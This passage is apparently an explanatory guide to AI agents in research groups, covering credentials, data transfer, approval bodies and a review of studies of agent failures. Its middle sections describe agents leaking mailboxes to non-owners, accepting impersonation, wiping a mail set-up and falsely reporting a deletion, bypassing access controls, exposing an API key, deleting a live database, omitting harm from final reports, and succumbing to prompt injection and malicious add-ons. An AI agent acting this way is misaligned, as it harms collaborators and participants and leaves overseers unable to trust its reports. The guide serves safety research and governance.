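# AI Agents in Research Groups: Credentials, External Actions and Collaborators' Data

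## What an AI agent in a research group can reach

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, files and accounts, so that the model's output can trigger actions as well as answer questions. A research agent takes several steps towards a goal on a researcher's behalf. It might search the literature, write and run analysis code, submit jobs to a computing cluster or work through a mailbox. It needs access to do any of this, and it is often given the researcher's own. Much of what a researcher can open belongs to others, such as co-authors, partner laboratories or the people who gave blood samples to a study.

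### From answers to actions

By itself, a language model takes in and produces text. It has no memory between calls and needs a surrounding program, the harness, to execute any tool request it generates, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and a single turn can contain hundreds of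 tool calls. The main product is whatever the agent changed along the way, and the final message may be only one line.

A chatbot user reads an answer and then decides what to do, whereas an agent may act before anyone reads its output. Human approval, meaning a person's explicit consent to a specific action before the agent carries it out, can ensure that a person decides first. In an autonomous workflow, the agent acts repeatedly without such approval until it reaches a goal or a limit. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* makes a similar distinction, counting a coding assistant as an agent once the researcher permits it to execute commands or submit jobs independently.

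This changes the consequences of an error. CU Information Science's *Working with AI Agent Frameworks* points out that a chatbot that invents a fact produces bad text, whereas an agent that does so may delete a file or send a message. Examples in Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* include publishing a draft, sharing a restricted folder too widely and writing to the wrong audience. Most of these are external actions, meaning that they affect people or systems outside the agent's own workspace. Some cannot be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, cited a press report of an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and could not reverse the change.

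### An invented example

In this invented case, a postdoc in an epidemiology group runs an agent on her university's cluster. She has given it access to her mailbox, a folder holding a partner university's unpublished draft, her cluster account, a code repository and a controlled-access genomic dataset. A provider releases controlled-access data only to named, approved users under a data use agreement, a contract that states who may use the data, for what purpose and under what safeguards. The postdoc is an approved user, but the agent is not.

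She asks the agent to rerun the main analysis with the extra variables the partners wanted, update the figures and let the co-authors know. The agent searches her mailbox for the partners' request and reads every matching thread, including one about a student's sick leave. It opens the draft to find out which statistical model the paper uses. It prints the first rows of the genomic file to check the column names, writes a script and submits a job to the cluster. When the job finishes, it pushes the new code to the repository and emails the figures to everyone on the most recent thread, including one person who has nothing to do with the paper. No attacker was involved, and nearly every step served the task she had set.

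| What the agent can open | Whose material is there | What it could do besides reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Everyone who writes to her | Send, forward or delete mail in her name |
| Shared folder | The partner university's authors | Overwrite the draft or change who can open it |
| Cluster account | Her group and, on shared storage, other groups | Spend the group's computing allocation, delete shared files |
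| Code repository | Her group and outside contributors | Publish code, and any data committed with it |
| Genomic dataset | The participants and the data provider | Copy records to places the agreement does not cover |

### Why the agent can usually go where she can

A credential is anything that proves to a system who is acting, such as a password, key or token. A token is a string that a system issues to grant its holder specific rights, often for a limited time. In language models, the word also refers to the fragments of text that a model processes. A credential's scope is the set of resources and operations it permits.

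The scopes that Google offers to programs connecting to Gmail vary widely. One covers only the labels on messages, another lets a program send mail, a third lets it read all messages and settings, and the widest lets it read, write, send and permanently delete any message. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. But these scopes divide access by type of operation, and none of those listed would let the postdoc's agent read the mail about one paper without also giving it access to her correspondence with students.

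Access to repositories can be limited more precisely. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes a fine-grained token, which can be limited to selected repositories and permissions, and an older "classic" token, which can reach every repository its owner can. Researchers on joint projects may need the classic kind, because outside collaborators cannot yet use fine-grained tokens on another organisation's repositories. If the postdoc gives her agent a classic token to work on the partner university's code, the agent can also reach all her other repositories.

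On a cluster there is often no cut at all. An agent that she starts from her own login session runs as her. NERSC, a supercomputing centre of the US Department of Energy, tells its users that coding agents have the same permissions as they do. It recommends a mode in which the agent can write only inside one working directory, and even then the agent can read everything the user can. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* adds that selecting a project directory does not necessarily close off the home directory, which may hold keys and other secrets. Lentner, in *Hello Computer Agentic AI*, a set of slides on Purdue University's cluster tools, has the short version: "If you can SSH, your agent can too." (SSH is the standard way of logging in to a remote computer.)

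Her permissions may also be wider than she realises. *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's research computing centre (USC CARC), describes a safeguard that blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's directory even where the file permissions would allow them. Loose permissions like that can go unnoticed for years if the people who hold them never look, but an agent searching the file system for a missing input may well come across them.

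Settings can narrow this access. The USC centre's configuration, for instance, denies agents access to private SSH keys. A harness can also run commands inside a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files and network connections they may use. The sandbox may cover less than the user assumes. In Codex, Bolin explains, it applies only to the built-in command tool, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Sandboxing commands to the project folder would therefore not restrict a mail connector. The general remedy is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task requires. Stanford University recommends it, along with service accounts (accounts made for programs rather than people) where feasible.

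### What leaves, and what stays behind

With most commercial agents, commands run on the researcher's machine or cluster, while the model runs in a company's data centre. USC CARC explains that at each step the client sends the context the model needs, including the prompt, relevant file contents, command output and error messages, but does not upload the whole project. Aalto University compares the agent to a script that packages code and data into a prompt, much as a person does when typing to a chatbot, except that the user no longer controls what is included.

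Approval prompts do not necessarily catch this transfer. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, describes a manual mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the safest for beginners. In that mode the agent asks before it edits a file but not before it reads one. The postdoc's agent could therefore open the partners' draft and send its text to the model provider without prompting her. Under the rules the guide describes, cloud agents may handle only public or made-up data unless the school has a contract with the provider, and most unpublished research is neither public nor made up. Running the model on the cluster avoids the transfer but does not prevent a wrongly addressed email.

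An agent's persistent memory is the notes and logs it keeps between sessions and reads again later. Claude Code saves its conversations in the user's home directory, according to the Kempner Institute. It also saves the login there, so a scheduled job can start the agent without anyone present.

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes in unusual detail a personal agent set-up that Alzahrani, a physician-scientist at King Abdulaziz University, documented over 115 days. The set-up had access to files, the command line, project repositories, scheduled jobs and outside services. By the end it included 17 directories for agents with different roles and 502 memory-related files. Alzahrani notes that unpublished projects, collaborators' messages and credentials can share such a workspace, and that the backup archive might also contain credentials and private project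 material. One person's account of their own system doesn't show what is typical, but it does show that the postdoc's five kinds of access are plausible.

The text an agent reads can also affect what it does. *When AI agents enter the lab*, by data stewards at the Technical University of Munich, observes that an agent chooses its next step from written descriptions, such as the notes attached to a function or a file of project conventions. This is useful when the group wrote the descriptions, but it also makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. Anyone who can email the postdoc can send text that her agent will read.

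### Who has a stake

The invented case involves seven parties.

- The researcher is the postdoc, who starts the agent and whose accounts it uses.
- The principal investigator leads the project and answers for it to the institution and the funder.
- The collaborators include the partner university's authors and the colleagues whose messages sit in the mailbox.
- The participants are the people whose genomes are in the dataset. They will probably never hear of the agent.
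- The institution provides the cluster and the mail system. It also has an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human participants, which many countries call a research ethics committee.
- The data provider approved the postdoc as a named user.
- The model provider is the company that runs the model and receives the text of each step.

Using an AI agent in a research group raises three ethical questions: whether the people whose material the agent exposes agreed to its use, whether the agent stays within the authority the researcher gave it, and who is responsible for what it does.

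The partners agreed that the postdoc could read their draft. They might also accept a program reading it, but they might object strongly to the text being sent to a company and kept in a memory file. She cannot make that decision for them. The participants are even further removed, because she knows what they agreed to only through a consent form, the data provider's conditions and a contract.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent in without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The postdoc's login may always have been able to delete the partners' draft, and everyone relied on her knowing not to. Guidance differs on how far an agent can be relied on in her place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterpart agencies in the United States,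 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. The postdoc's set-up clearly conflicts with that advice. Research computing centres tend to be more permissive. NERSC, for example, allows agents as "user-directed development assistants" on authorised project work, but rules out prohibited data and attempts to bypass access controls. The advice differs partly because the six agencies were writing for government, critical infrastructure and industry, although a genomic dataset is sensitive in either setting.

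The computing centres largely agree that the account holder is responsible for what an agent does. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* extends this to any breach of a data use agreement. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre, adds that the agent's work counts against the user's computing allocation. The rule is clear, and it gives the one person who can stop the agent a reason to watch it. But Purdue also notes that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them, so users may be held accountable for commands they had no time to check.

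The rule also doesn't cover everything that other parties control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, assigns model developers continuing work on defences against prompt injection. It leaves those who deploy agents to restrict access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep audit logs, which record each action, who or what took it, when, and under whose authority. A postdoc can do some of this, but she does not administer the cluster or the mail system, and she may not know what her principal investigator promised the partner university. Harvard FASRC tells account holders who are unsure about running an agent on restricted data to consult their principal investigator. The investigator can only give a useful answer after learning what the agent can open.

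## What has gone wrong when agents had real accounts

The postdoc's case is invented, and there are few records of what agents have done with real accounts in research settings. One physician-scientist kept a log for four months, and one laboratory gave agents their own email accounts and invited researchers to try to break the agents. Two other teams have since run controlled tests, one without an attacker, and a public competition has measured how often an attacker's hidden text works.

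### One researcher's log

In the 115-day set-up described in the previous section, Alzahrani gave the agent instructions over Discord, a messaging service. The surviving logs cover 96 active days and contain 2,385 tool calls, about 25 a day. They also contain 18,596 messages returning tool results, nearly eight times as many, so the count of calls is probably too low. Alzahrani did not sort the calls by type, so nobody can tell from the figures how many sent, published or deleted something outside the workspace.

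Alzahrani counted 889 failures, checks, corrections and new rules in the memory files, and this is the figure readers are most likely to misread. It equals 37% of the number of tool calls, but that percentage is not an error rate because the count includes more than failures.

The supplement to the study proposes five classes for these events. A verification event is a check, such as confirming a citation's identifier. A correction is the repair of an error, and a protocol event is a new standing rule, such as a checklist for external actions or a rule on handling credentials. A safety event is a harmful disclosure or action that someone prevented or put right. Only the fifth class, failure, covers completed actions with a wrong result, such as duplicate sends, a bad identifier and a broken software release. Alzahrani does not give a count for each class. A single duplicate email could be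 logged as a failure, a correction and a protocol event, and a researcher who checked the agent's work more carefully would log more events.

The source of the events is also a problem. Alzahrani extracted them by keyword from notes that the researcher and the agent had written, so any mistake that neither wrote down is missing. No second person coded the events. Alzahrani warns in the supplement that the total "should not be used as a rate until classified", but uses it as one in the main text, reporting 9.26 "governance" events per active day. The log supports the more modest claims that the agent sent some things twice and that its user found it necessary to write rules about credentials and external actions.

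### Twenty researchers and six agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) built six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instruction files. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 using the agents and trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and held administrative control, and everyone else was a non-owner.

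The team wrote up eleven case studies of things that went wrong. In one, non-owners made requests of the agents. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One of them refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed the owner's private email address while refusing. An agent called Ash, which ran on Kimi, disclosed much more. A researcher complained to it about lost emails, rejected every fix it offered, accused it of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. The researcher then asked for a table of all recent messages. Ash returned a file of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When asked, it then supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

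Another case tested whether an agent would protect sensitive details that nobody had marked as secret. The team invented an owner for an agent called Jarvis and planted a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the owner's ordinary correspondence. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number. But when the non-owner cited a deadline and asked for the emails, Jarvis handed over everything unredacted. The number was in the emails because a harmless reply ("we are processing your request") included the earlier message, which is common in study coordinators' mailboxes.

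In a case the team calls a disproportionate response, a non-owner emailed the agent Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. Under continued pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked for confirmation twice, but this didn't help because it asked the non-owner, who agreed both times, instead of the owner. Ash then wiped its local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website, but Ash couldn't use its mail at all until the owner reinstalled the software.

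In the last of the four cases, a non-owner changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where this person and Ash had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent user ID and refused. The same person then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no history to compare against and accepted the display name as proof. It then deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not necessarily on other services.

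Some failures involved no deception. Ash, asked to monitor a file, started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. When a non-owner told two agents to respond to each other's messages, the exchange ran for at least nine days. Shapira and colleagues add in a later web version of the paper that one agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered. Nobody had specified when to stop. Alzahrani doesn't explain the duplicate sends in the log, but a missing stopping rule would be an ordinary explanation.

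### Where the agents held firm

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents did better than the testers expected. One agent declined to spread a malicious broadcast to other agents, whether the instructions came encoded, inside an image or disguised as system commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender address, even after the tester explained that it was an exercise with no victim. Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to alter them in the mail server's files, although it was technically able to.

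In a fourth case, someone emailed both Claude agents claiming to be their real owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which was supposedly compromised, so a real impostor would have passed the check. In the fifth case, which arose spontaneously, one agent noticed that the same researcher had sent both of them similar requests for files. It warned the other, which then adopted a stricter policy.

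These successes are weaker evidence than the failures. One example is enough to prove that an agent can leak a mailbox, but an agent that refuses once may still comply on the next attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded. The team did not set out to estimate a failure rate and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the study gives no such rate.

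In the web version, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that untrusted people should have no direct channel to an agent. A research group could avoid the Discord failures by following that advice, but it would find it harder to close a mailbox to strangers. The experiment shows what can happen when an agent with wide access hears from several people and has no reliable way to tell who may instruct it. It doesn't show how often this happens in a normal laboratory, or how newer models would behave. Later tests have used newer models, but in controlled comparisons rather than with twenty people improvising.

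### Failures with nobody behind them

Most of the failures in that laboratory happened because someone pushed the agents. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a person. The team gave them small, harmless tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing a dataset at a web address, and put one of seven ordinary obstacles in the way. These included a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent had no permission to read and a server that rejected requests as too frequent. Each task also had a version without the obstacle. The team tested nine models in five harnesses, running the agents in isolated software environments with a simulated email tool.

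Agents showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (65%) of 2,000 runs with an error. These behaviours included searching far beyond the task, getting around access controls, giving themselves higher privileges, disclosing private content and trying to contact outsiders. Agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. Under the same grading, 406 successful runs without an error contained one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the grading was not simply penalising normal work.

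In one run, an agent was supposed to analyse a data file that did not exist, and a search address returned a web page instead. The agent read the page's code as if it were a table, computed summaries from it, saved the result as a data file and reported a successful analysis. In another run, an agent that could not open a file found that it had administrator rights. It printed the system's entire environment, which included the protected value it had been looking for and the team's OpenAI key.

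While the team was still setting up, an agent running GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website. It guessed other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file held a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

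The 65% figure needs some discounting because it includes plans, failed attempts and bad advice, such as telling the user to loosen a file's permissions, as well as completed actions. It also depends on the mix of obstacles. In each main harness, 120 of GPT-5's 228 error runs came from a single scenario, the missing web page. A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of the 260 behaviour labels they checked, but when a second model graded 150 runs, the two models agreed only 82% of the time on whether a run contained such behaviour. The results suggest that an agent that meets an obstacle will often go further than anyone asked, but they don't show that 65% of blocked tasks end in damage.

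The problem persisted in more capable models. Across the GPT models, five of the thirteen types of behaviour became steadily more common as capability rose. A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 found medium- or high-severity behaviour in 53 of 80 runs. That model disclosed more of what it had done, leaving out 32% of the behaviours. A mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal produced more of these behaviours.

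Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents already described in the news or in company reports. They rebuilt 96 of them offline, almost always with a control version that removed only the blamed cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the rebuilt version, the project's software tests run against the live database and wipe it, while in the control they use a temporary one. Across cases with and without an attacker, five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. A program determined whether harm had occurred from the final state of the system, not from the agents' own reports.

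Seventy-two of the eligible incidents caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target and taking a high-impact step that a human process would have checked or limited. One assistant had been told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it condensed its running history to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails. In another incident, coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts.

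Like the 65%, these rates apply only when a hazard lies in the agent's path, as one does in every rebuild. They do not measure how many hazards a typical project contains. The catalogue also over-represents incidents that people write about. Even so, the comparison with controls is the best evidence available on why agents do harm. In 64 of the 164 harmful runs of two models, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger but never named the danger before acting.

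Wang and colleagues then tested remedies on cases that the models usually got wrong. When the user's message repeated the relevant rule, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Adding a note after each tool output that stated both the hazard and its consequence reduced this to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62% of runs. A general instruction to be careful is therefore unlikely to protect a group's shared storage. A specific warning at the moment of action is more likely to work, but someone has to know about the hazard to write it.

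There are signs of improvement. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 of the rebuilt cases, where the rates for the five earlier models ranged from 15% to 35%. Wang and colleagues also ran ten cases of destructive actions in two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in the same case, which involved placeholder files that looked like real copies. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission first.

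### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as one stream of text, including the user's request, the harness's standing instructions and the contents of any email it opens. Nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts carry authority. Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside material, which makes injection less likely to succeed, but Shapira and colleagues regard the weakness as structural rather than a bug that developers can fix.

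Persistent memory can make an injection last beyond the conversation in which it occurs. In one case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to co-write rules for the Discord server and save a link to the document in memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, and later edits led Ash to remove people from the server and try to get other agents to shut down, long after it had accepted the rules.

The largest measurement comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails, code files and web pages. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and leave no hint of it in the final message to the user. In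 one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of real attacks. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, whereas a stranger writing to the postdoc would have neither advantage. But an attack that worked and left a visible trace usually did not count, so the figures may miss some harm. A low success rate per attempt also offers limited reassurance, because at 0.5% an attacker succeeds about once in 200 tries, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

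The models in that competition are now at least a generation old. Wang and colleagues tested later ones. Their cases built on untrusted instructions caused harm in none of 138 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% and 9% of runs with two GPT-5.6 models, 22% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 28% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Twelve of the cases copied published attacks on commercial products, and those succeeded in only 2 of 180 runs. But these tests mostly replayed fixed texts, while the competitors could watch an attempt fail and adjust it. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore shows resistance to known attacks, but not how it would do against a person who keeps adjusting the attack.

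Malicious add-ons were far more dangerous. Agents often load tools or written procedures made by other people, and a user may install one without reading it. In the rebuilt cases where an add-on was malicious or had changed after approval, all five models caused harm in about half of runs or more, up to 73%. The user has chosen to trust the add-on, so an agent that follows its instructions is doing what it was set up to do. A model's skill at spotting suspicious emails won't protect a research group that swaps add-ons as casually as it swaps analysis scripts.

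The available counts don't settle how much a group should worry about attackers compared with plain mistakes. Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety tests focus too much on attacks, and the recorded harm supports that conclusion. But reported incidents may undercount successful injections, because concealment is part of the attack and victims may have nothing to report. It makes more sense for a group to address mistakes first, though an agent that reads mail from strangers needs protection against both mistakes and attacks.

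### Four kinds of failure and how to spot them

Nearly all of these cases involve one or more of four kinds of failure. Each kind leaves a different sign, which seldom appears in the agent's final message.

| Kind of failure | What happens | The sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | The agent pursues the user's task but acts on the wrong thing, too often or by excessive means | A change that the task did not need, such as a second copy of an email or a missing file |
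| Misread authority | The agent acts for someone who may not instruct it, or uses access that nobody meant it to use | A step in the log that traces back to another person's request, or to a permission outside the task |
| Hostile input | Text or a tool from an attacker redirects the agent | An action with no link to the task, soon after the agent opened outside material or used a new add-on |
| False report of completion | The agent reports a result that it did not achieve, or leaves out harm that it did | A final message that disagrees with the sent mail, the files or the job queue |

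A single incident can belong to several rows. When Ash wiped its mail set-up, it took an excessive step at a non-owner's request and then reported a deletion that had not happened. It still matters to separate the kinds of failure because they need different remedies. A better check on who was asking would have stopped Ash's reset, but it would not have helped the agent that mistook a web page for a dataset.

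Mistaken actions are often the easiest to notice, because someone eventually finds a file missing or receives an email twice. It is harder to notice when an agent obeys someone who has no authority to instruct it, because the action itself may be ordinary. A mail assistant is meant to forward threads, for example, but doing so is a breach if the wrong person asked. To find the breach, someone has to compare the log with a list of who may instruct the agent, and many groups will not have written one.

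An action caused by hostile input can look like the agent's own mistake. The competition's organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read. A log can distinguish the two causes only if it records what the agent read just before it acted, as well as the action itself.

False reports from agents make the other failures harder to find. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and the smaller of the two GPT-5.6 models did so in 18 of 49. A postdoc who asks her agent whether the figures went to the right people may get a confident but wrong answer, so she has to check the sent folder herself.

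## Finding out whose approval is needed before the agent starts

A university rarely has one office that can approve a research agent. It reviews software, studies, datasets, computing and laboratory hazards separately, and each reviewer sees only part of what the agent does. The postdoc's agent involves most of these areas in a single task. She has to find out whose approval she needs before she starts it, because several of the reviewers give approval only in advance.

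| Body | What brings it in | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| IT security and vendor review | A tool the university has not approved, or an approved tool used with more sensitive data | The contract with the company, where the text goes, whether the company keeps it or trains on it |
| IRB | Research about living people that involves contact with them or identifiable private information | Risks to participants, consent, confidentiality |
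| Data ethics committee (university) or data access committee (data provider) | A new use of restricted data, or a request for a controlled-access dataset | Whether the purpose, the users and the safeguards are acceptable |
| Computing centre | An agent that runs on the cluster | Security, load on shared machines, unattended runs |
| Funder | Conditions in the call for proposals or the award | How the applicants used AI, and what part it plays in the project |
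| Biosafety committee | Laboratory work with pathogens, recombinant DNA or similar hazards | Containment, procedures, training |

The university's data ethics committee and the provider's data access committee may disagree about the same file, and approval from one does not override the other's refusal. The biosafety committee reviews experiments, so it does not need to review an agent that only summarises papers about a virus. But an agent that edits a laboratory robot's protocol might change a procedure the committee has already approved.

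Funders have so far said more about grant applications than about agents. Harvard Catalyst's *Federal Guidance* lists a US National Institutes of Health rule, in force since 25 September 2025, against applications that generative AI has substantially drafted or developed. A group that lets its agent write a grant proposal could break this rule. Rerunning an analysis under an existing grant would not, although the award's terms may add other conditions.

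### When an IRB has jurisdiction

In the United States, an IRB's remit comes from federal rules known as the Common Rule, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). These rules apply only to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A university, sponsor or journal may also require review of other research.

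These rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. They exclude some activities, including oral history, journalism and disease surveillance that a public health authority orders or authorises. An epidemiology group may use the same agent and the same kind of data for such surveillance one month and for research the next, but only the research would fall within the IRB's remit.

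A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research does one of two things:

- obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens

Interaction includes communication between an investigator and a subject. Private information includes anything a person has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is.

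An agent can bring a project under either part of the definition. Emailing participants a follow-up question is communication. The rules refer only to communication by an investigator, but it would be hard to argue that a message sent from the postdoc's account for her study was not hers.

The second part is less predictable. Suppose the provider of the genomic dataset replaced every name with a code and kept the key. If the postdoc cannot readily find out who the participants are, she is not handling identifiable private information, and the Common Rule may not count them as human subjects. Her most sensitive file could then fall outside IRB review, leaving the data provider's committee as the main check on its use.

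The agent makes that conclusion less certain. The rules cover an investigator who *generates* identifiable information as well as one who receives it, and this agent can read both the coded records and a mailbox. If an old email thread pairs a participant's name with a sample number, the agent could link that person to their coded record without anyone intending it. The agents that Jha and colleagues tested often searched far beyond their task when something was missing. The Common Rule requires federal departments to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and to assess which techniques can generate identifiable information, but a research group can't wait for the result.

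IRB approval also doesn't replace any other approval needed to use the agent. The Common Rule defines IRB approval as a decision that the research may go ahead within the limits set by the IRB "and by other institutional and federal requirements".

### What four universities ask

The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* draws one of the clearer lines between AI uses that researchers must declare to the IRB and those they need not. Since May 2026 the university's IRB application has asked whether a study uses AI. Researchers must answer yes if AI interacts with participants, analyses research data or produces outputs that inform study activities. They can answer no if they use it only for general project support, such as drafting documents or taking meeting notes, on the understanding that this involves no identifiable data.

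In a follow-up question, applicants state whether the tool is provided by the university, an outside company, or the research team and its collaborators. They also describe what goes into the system, what comes out, how they will handle errors and which third parties receive data. Michigan suggests stating in the protocol whether the system operates with limited human oversight. Its examples include agentic AI, which it describes as systems that carry out multi-step actions with external tools.

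If the study came before Michigan's IRB, the postdoc would have to answer yes, because the agent analyses research data. A colleague who used an agent only to sort mail and schedule meetings would probably answer no. But the condition about identifiable data is hard to meet with an agent that can search a whole mailbox. While scheduling a meeting, it may open a message in which a study nurse names a participant. What the agent can open is therefore a better guide to the right answer than what its user plans to ask it to do.

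Michigan also requires the IRB to approve any change to a study's AI use before the change takes effect. Connecting the agent to a mailbox not listed in the application would surely count as a change. The guidance does not make clear whether a vendor's routine switch to a newer model also counts. A group that runs a commercial agent for a year will probably go through several such switches, so it should ask the IRB at the start whether they need approval.

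The University of Washington has a more demanding requirement that applies to fewer researchers. Since August 2025, it has required a separate AI supplement with some IRB applications. This applies to studies led by principal investigators in its School of Medicine that either aim to enrol UW Medicine patients or use UW Medicine data, which the university defines broadly to include much more than clinical records. For these studies, the supplement covers AI that helps run the study, for example by recruiting participants, transcribing interviews or analysing data, as well as AI that researchers are developing. A tool that UW Medicine has already approved for its clinical care and business operations is exempt as long as researchers use it for the approved purpose.

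Washington has also changed how it interprets the federal definition of a human subject. Some studies that reuse data once considered de-identified now need IRB review, because AI may re-identify the people in it. If the postdoc worked there, she could not assume that her study needs no IRB review because the genomic file is coded. Whether a study needs review therefore depends partly on the institution, even though the federal text is the same in Seattle and Ann Arbor.

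Purdue University's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) takes a different approach, basing approval on the tool and the data. Any generative AI tool that is not on the university's approved list needs an IT review, even if Purdue staff built it. For sensitive or restricted data, the tool must be on the list for that class of data, and the Data Ethics Committee must also approve the particular use. A researcher who has a suitable tool for one project therefore still needs the committee's approval before using it on another project's restricted data.

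Purdue's policy also requires users to report immediately if non-public data reach an AI tool without prior approval of the system or the use. An agent's user could trigger this duty without realizing it, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model. If an unapproved agent opened even one unpublished draft, its user would have to report it.

Texas A&M University System's *Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2026), a regulation revised on 27 July, restricts the use of externally hosted AI tools on non-public internal information, which includes unpublished research. Researchers may use such a tool only if the university system or one of its members has a contract covering it and the tool has technical and organisational controls against unauthorised access, retention, use and disclosure. They may use a tool that a member institution hosts and controls on most such material if it meets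 the security rules. A central research security office reviews agreements for tools that will handle classified, export-controlled or controlled unclassified research.

The Texas A&M regulation gives the IRB a smaller role than Michigan does. It directs researchers to ask the IRB when a project evaluates AI tools in a way that may involve human subjects, and it requires review of certain AI models for healthcare. It has no general question about AI used to conduct the study. It does, however, direct an IRB that doesn't understand the AI under review to bring in someone who does.

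The same agent could therefore require an IRB declaration at Michigan, a long supplement or nothing extra at Washington, two separate approvals at Purdue and a contract check at Texas A&M. All four universities focus much more on the data that enter a tool than on what the tool can do afterwards. Only Michigan's guidance mentions agentic AI, and even Michigan doesn't ask applicants to list the accounts an agent holds or the external actions it can take, so an applicant could answer every question correctly without disclosing that the agent sends email.

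### The European position

Two European texts from spring 2026 are relevant. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), whose third version appeared in May, are non-binding recommendations. The second text comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. It interprets a binding law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

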